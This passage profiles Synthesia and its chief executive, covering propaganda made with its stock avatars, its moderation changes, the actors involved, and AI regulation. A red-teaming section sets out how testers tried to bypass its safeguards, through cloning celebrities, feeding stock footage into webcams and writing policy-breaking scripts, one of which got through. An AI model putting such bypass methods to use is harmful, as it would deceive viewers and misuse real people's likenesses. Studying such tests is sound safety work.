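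Riparbelli has responded by keeping to business videos with human speakers and treating the general models as suppliers. Synthesia's customers can use Google's Veo 3.1 to generate background footage, according to Synthesia's *All-in-one AI Video platform for business*. This works as long as customers need Synthesia for the presenter. Once a general model can keep one person's face and voice steady through a long video, the avatar will be worth much less, and Synthesia will depend on the editing, approval and publishing tools around it. Riparbelli has been preparing for that, but Lekhi warns that rivals are improving on compliance too. The 94% growth in 2025 shows that competition had not hurt Synthesia badly by then, but it is weaker evidence about 2026, when the general models were better.

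### A stock-market listing and the top job

Riparbelli told Sifted in July 2025 that he had no plans to list Synthesia on a stock exchange soon. He called a London listing "very, very unattractive", citing low trading volumes there and how little British pension funds invest in technology, but said the subject was not his area of expertise.

The Series E made a listing less urgent. As part of the deal, Synthesia arranged for long-serving employees to sell some of their shares at the $4 billion valuation while the company stayed private. *Synthesia Hits $4B Valuation in Series E, Adds Nasdaq-Backed Employee Liquidity* (Hawley, 2026) explains that Nasdaq ran this as a private sale, not on its stock exchange.

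When Sifted also asked whether he would lead Synthesia all the way, Riparbelli said he was happy to if he was the right person, and otherwise happy to "pass the reins" at some point. GV's interview after the Series E still lists him as chief executive, and Synthesia has announced no successor since.

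## Misuse of the avatars and Riparbelli's views on AI

Synthesia's stock avatars are ready-made presenters modelled on hired actors. They speak any script a customer types unless the company blocks it. Training departments pay for this service, and from late 2022 people also used it to make political propaganda.

### Fake newsreaders

Late that year, pro-China accounts on Facebook and Twitter shared clips from a fictitious broadcaster called Wolf News. Its presenters praised Beijing's role at a global summit and criticised the lack of action against gun violence in the United States, according to Semafor's *AI avatars are spreading pro-Venezuela propaganda* (2023). Investigators concluded that the presenters were almost certainly Synthesia avatars, and The Record's *Deepfake news anchors spread Chinese propaganda on social media* notes that the company's website listed the same two faces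 as "Anna" and "Jason".

In early 2023, another set of videos urged support for the military government of Burkina Faso, in West Africa. In one, an avatar called Alicia, a "pan-Africanist" with an American accent, asked the African people to back the authorities. Synthesia banned the account responsible but did not disclose who was behind it.

A later example was House of News en Español, a made-up channel whose presenters spoke English despite its name. One presenter asked whether the media had exaggerated Venezuela's poverty and cited figures suggesting they had. Another linked the opposition's former interim government to the alleged mismanagement of $152 million, according to The Irish Times' *Deep fake news videos ramp up misinformation in Venezuela* (2023). Venezuelan state television showed the clips as if they came from a real American channel. YouTube later suspended five accounts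 that had shared such material, including House of News.

Freedom House, which monitors political freedom, described the Venezuelan and Chinese videos in its October 2023 report, *Freedom on the Net 2023*. It counted at least 16 countries in which people had used AI to distort information on political or social issues. A Freedom House photo caption wrongly credits Synthesia with creating House of News, whose makers used the company's self-service software. Gizmodo had to amend its article *Generative AI Is the Newest Tool in the Dictator's Handbook* on the same point.

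Freedom House judged the Wolf News clips to be of poor quality and found that they had not reached many people. Semafor noticed that one House of News avatar's speech was slightly out of sync with its mouth. The Venezuelan clips probably had a much larger audience than the Chinese ones, because a national broadcaster backed them.

### How the videos passed the checks

Riparbelli said at the time that the Wolf News videos broke Synthesia's terms of service. The Record found that in early 2023 the company's website still made a much stronger promise, that Synthesia would not offer its software for public use and would review all content before its "trusted customers" published it. Anyone had been able to subscribe for about two years by then, so the commitment not to offer the software publicly was out of date, and the commitment to review all content had failed.

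Alexandru Voica, the company's head of corporate affairs, later gave a more specific explanation in AFP's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms... and regretted it* (2025). He said a few videos had got through partly because of a gap in enforcement, as moderators were not catching material that was factually accurate but polarising, or that made exaggerated claims.

When a reporter showed Riparbelli one of the Wolf News videos in 2023, he replied that it was "very difficult to ascertain that this is misinformation". In December 2024 he told The TED AI Show about an unnamed video on a divisive subject that a big newspaper had treated as propaganda. He said Synthesia had checked the video and found it entirely factual. He added that it might have been slanted to make people believe something, but that this was true of all communication.

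Riparbelli has a point that opinion is hard to moderate, but checking facts sentence by sentence misses what was wrong with these videos. House of News would have been deceptive even if every figure about the Venezuelan economy had been correct, because viewers thought an American newsroom had done the reporting. A moderator who knew nothing about Venezuela could have spotted that from the presenter at a news desk, the channel name and the account's lack of connection to any broadcaster.

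### The actors

The Guardian interviewed several of the people whose likenesses the avatars use in October 2024. The best known is Dan Dewhirst, a British actor with a part in Ridley Scott's *Prometheus*, whose avatar presented some of the Venezuelan videos. Far Out's *How did British actor Dan Dewhirst become the face of Venezuelan political propaganda?* dates his contract with Synthesia to 2021, while International Business Times' *Actor Sells Likeness To AI Firm* gives 2022. The earlier date fits better, since Dewhirst took the job at the height of the pandemic and saw the video about two years later.

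Before signing, he worried about how broad the contract was and consulted his agent, his union and lawyers. Synthesia assured him that nobody would use the avatar for anything illegal or unsavoury. He later described himself as "literally the face of fake news" and spoke of his dread and shame that he might have done something terrible.

Connor Yeates, an actor and model, signed a three-year contract for €4,600 while he was sleeping on a friend's sofa. His avatar was later used to promote Ibrahim Traoré, who took power in Burkina Faso in a 2022 coup. Futurism based the headline of its article about the Guardian interviews on the words of one performer, who worried, "People will think I am involved in the coup."

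Dewhirst also told the Guardian that he may have lost clients. This is hard to check, because actors seldom learn why a job went to someone else. The distress is much better documented than the financial loss, and it doesn't depend on how many people the videos persuaded.

Unlike most victims of deepfakes, the actors had agreed to let Synthesia copy their faces. But they had no say over individual scripts and had to rely on the company's promise to block harmful ones, which it broke in 2022 and 2023.

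### What Synthesia changed

Riparbelli told The TED AI Show that the company had followed a framework of "Consent, Control, and Collaboration" since its founding. Consent means that Synthesia never makes an avatar of anyone without explicit permission, even of a celebrity for satire, which he says means giving up some free publicity. This protects outsiders from being cloned, but it could not help Dewhirst, whose problem fell under "Control", Riparbelli's term for content moderation.

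From 10 October 2024, according to International Business Times, Synthesia allowed only customers with an enterprise account and a custom avatar to make political content. If Synthesia enforces the rule, stock actors' faces should not appear in new political videos. Riparbelli said the company had also restricted news and current affairs. He called this a shame, because charities and citizen journalists had been making great videos, but said the material had become too difficult to manage.

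Stricter moderation also blocks more innocent videos. Synthesia received over 5,500 appeals from users in 2024 and granted 21.5% of them, according to its *Introducing Futuresafe, our new responsible creation report*. In 2025 it received 12,450 appeals and granted about 31%, according to its *Why we're partnering with Cinder*. The number of blocks it admitted were mistakes therefore rose from roughly 1,200 to 3,900. Synthesia presents the 2025 figures as what a healthy system should produce. But users appeal only when a video is blocked, so the figures don't measure how many harmful videos got through.

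In March 2025 Synthesia also offered some of its actors a stake in the company. *Synthesia launches talent experience program* (Voica, 2025) announced a $1 million pool of shares, from which selected actors would receive options that vest monthly over up to four years. The pool was worth about 0.05 per cent of the company at its January 2025 valuation. It is for actors whose avatars have been popular with customers or have featured in Synthesia's marketing, so it rewards success rather than compensating for misuse. Other actors still get a flat fee for a three-year licence.

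Two other terms in the same announcement may matter more to an actor in Dewhirst's position. Synthesia bars customers from using stock avatars in paid social media advertising, and actors can withdraw at any time, after which Synthesia deletes the avatar. Withdrawal prevents new videos but doesn't remove clips that a state broadcaster has already copied.

These terms compare well with what AFP found elsewhere in the industry. Adam Coy, a New York actor, sold a year's use of his face and voice to another company for $1,000. His partner's mother later came across his double claiming to be from the future and predicting disasters, a use the contract allowed. AFP's reporter also got an avatar on one rival platform to say outrageous things.

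Synthesia's consent rule is harder to enforce for a newer feature that lets customers generate a presenter's appearance with an image model, without filming anyone. Synthesia acknowledges that for these avatars it relies more than before on the models' outside suppliers to block likenesses of real people who have not consented.

### The test in Arlington

In October 2024 Synthesia let outsiders test its safeguards through red teaming, in which testers act as hostile users and report what they manage to do. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised the exercise with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The other participating companies were Meta, Anote and Robust Intelligence, which belongs to Cisco. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), the 30 testers worked in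 two teams and were the top scorers among 457 people enrolled in an earlier online exercise.

The only detailed account of Synthesia's results is by its head of security, Martin Tschammer. The testers first made avatars of themselves with a laptop webcam, to check that the system accepted honest requests. Then they tried to clone other people. Some chose celebrities or politicians, some fed stock footage into the webcam stream, and some worked in pairs, with one supplying the face and the other the voice. One submitted a YouTube video of the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Tschammer says that there were over 40 attempts to create avatars and that the system stopped every one that lacked consent.

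In the second part, the testers used scripts meant to break six of the company's policies, including those on political content, fraud, hatred and medical advice. They made over 75 attempts, and automated filters and human moderators blocked all but one. The video that got through used a script written by ChatGPT and made confusing claims about sunlight and cancer.

These are good results, but the numbers are small. The 40 or so attempts seem to include honest ones, in which testers cloned themselves. If all 30 testers began that way, only a dozen or so attempts were attacks. Even if twelve attacks all failed, the system could still let through as many as 22% of such attacks, at the usual 95% confidence level. If all 40 attempts had been attacks, the true figure could still be as high as 7%.

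The filters missed one of about 75 harmful scripts, or 1.3%. At that rate, someone who submitted 50 would have roughly an even chance of getting at least one published, unless Synthesia banned the account first, as it did with repeat offenders during the test. The test is fair evidence that Synthesia had blocked the obvious ways to publish harmful videos. But the testers had only a few days, so it can't show how a propagandist with months to learn what the filters miss would fare.

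Outsiders cannot check the figures either. The organisers never published their full report, reportedly because officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The report covered 139 new ways of getting round the safeguards of the systems tested, but it is not known how many worked on Synthesia. Kennedy and colleagues give no results by company. In the blog post *Red Teaming 2*, one tester described setting out to exploit all four systems, including the video avatars, and added "boy howdy, did we", but did not say which had failed.

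Two investigators from the consultancy Risky Business Solutions, one of them a former analyst at the US National Security Agency, also spent a month testing Synthesia's moderation, according to the company's *Navigating the complexities of content moderation*. In 2026 the Belgian broadcaster RTBF tried several AI video tools for a programme on scams. Synthesia reports that it refused to make deepfakes, political propaganda and investment scams, while several rivals made all three. The comparison is useful because a journalist chose the tests, but the account of the results is again the company's own.

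### Believing nothing online

Riparbelli does not expect moderation to solve the problem. He told The TED AI Show that people should come to "believe nothing" they see online and assume everything is a Hollywood film, which he thinks would be healthy. Most people who read a random tweet announcing a world war already look for a second source, and he expects them to learn to treat video the same way.

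Freedom House describes a serious problem known as the liar's dividend. When people know that fakes are common, a guilty person can dismiss real evidence as fake. In April 2023, leaked recordings caught Palanivel Thiagarajan, a politician in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, disparaging his colleagues. He claimed that the recordings were machine-generated, but independent researchers found that at least one was authentic. Disbelieving everything mostly helps people who have something to deny.

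Riparbelli proposes to counter misuse by verifying where media comes from. Synthesia works with Adobe and other companies on C2PA, a technical standard for recording that information. In the system he envisions, a phone, Photoshop or Synthesia would register each new item in a worldwide database, perhaps a blockchain. YouTube would then look up an uploaded video and show who made it, when and with which tools, so anything unverified would stand out.

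This would have worked well against House of News, because a label reading "made with Synthesia" would have revealed the deception to anyone who knew what Synthesia was. It would do much less for the Tamil Nadu recordings. Someone who secretly records a politician has good reason not to register the file under their own name, so if people distrusted unregistered media, a genuine leak would look as suspicious as a fake.

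He is less settled on who should be responsible for stopping harmful videos. In 2023, after the Wolf News affair, he called on policymakers to set rules. In 2024 he pointed out that nobody blames Microsoft if a school shooter writes a manifesto in Word, and that society has traditionally held the sites that distribute such material responsible. Still, he thought makers of new tools were right to be "extra careful" at first, and said views might be different in 10 or 15 years. The comparison with Word leaves out that Synthesia supplies a trustworthy-looking human presenter rather than a blank page, and that a stock avatar shows a real person with a reputation to lose.

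### Video in place of text

Riparbelli argues that video will replace much of what people now do by reading and writing. On the same programme he argued that text loses most of what a listener gets from meeting a speaker, and that people have been trying since cave paintings to make communication feel more like real life. "Nobody reads anymore," he said of corporate email. He expects people to stop opening long written messages and their inboxes to look more like TikTok.

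He cited a study that Synthesia did with University College London, Agapito's university. People finished videos with avatars faster than videos with human presenters, and they preferred AI videos to text by a wide margin for learning. These results don't show that viewers learned more from the AI videos, and he gave no figures for what they remembered.

His explanation for the faster viewing also weakens the larger claim. Human presenters ramble, he said, so viewers go back to hear a section again, whereas an avatar reads a concise script. By that account, the avatar did better because someone had written and edited the script, so Synthesia's product may well reduce how much office workers read but still depends on someone who can write.

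Riparbelli expects avatars to replace people in only some roles. He thinks software will take over customer support without anyone minding, because callers only want their problem solved. But he thinks hotel guests, and buyers who value a relationship, will still want a person. He also expects AI to replace people who type in spreadsheets long before it replaces a good waiter.

### The AI Act and British regulation

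In July 2025, two years after asking for rules, Riparbelli complained to Sifted about "stupid" ones. He was referring to the European Union's AI Act, which was adopted in 2024 and takes effect in stages. He argued that Europe's technology industry is young and that lawmakers should leave it alone. Although he does not support Brexit, he said it might turn out to have saved the British economy by keeping Britain out of such rules. He also described meeting a member of the European Parliament who arrived to discuss AI with a briefcase, a stack of papers and no laptop. He said he was fine with people wanting to regulate but could not respect the opinion of someone who did not understand the subject.

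In June 2025, he and dozens of other European technology leaders signed an open letter asking the EU to pause the Act's rollout. The EU refused, but that November the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The proposal would give the signatories part of what they wanted, though their letter may have had little to do with it.

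Riparbelli did not tell Sifted which provisions he objected to, and a politician's fondness for paper is poor evidence against a law. A better argument for his view is that compliance costs weigh most on young companies, which have fewer lawyers and less money than Google. But his own experience also supports the case for regulation. He told The TED AI Show that strict moderation might be slowing Synthesia's growth and creating an opportunity for competitors. If so, a common legal minimum would help Synthesia, because rivals that now produce scams and propaganda would have to bear the same costs.

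The company has also used regulation as a selling point. In the announcement about actors' shares, four months before the Sifted interview, Voica praised the "high standards" of North American and European rules and contrasted Synthesia with competitors based in less regulated regions. Although Synthesia is based in London, the AI Act still applies to it when it sells to customers in the EU.

Voica took a harder line in September 2026, when the argument had moved to Britain. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had just declared the country's existing framework not "fit for purpose" and called for an AI bill and an independent regulator. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had urged companies to slow the development of more powerful models so that safety measures could catch up. *British AI firm Synthesia warns 'sci-fi' fears risk choking UK tech* (Koopman, 2026) quotes Voica as saying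 that there was "no evidence" that AI was already out of control, and that the people who believed it was were "amazing sci-fi writers" with skilled lobbyists.

Voica's practical concern was that rules against hypothetical catastrophes would apply to ordinary businesses, such as a British company adding a model to its customer service. That could happen if Parliament drafted the law badly. But the committee wanted approval before deployment only for some high-risk systems, and his example would probably face the lighter requirements proposed for the rest. The remark about science fiction also doesn't answer Amodei, because a person can accept that AI is under control today and still want more time, as he did, before the models become more powerful.
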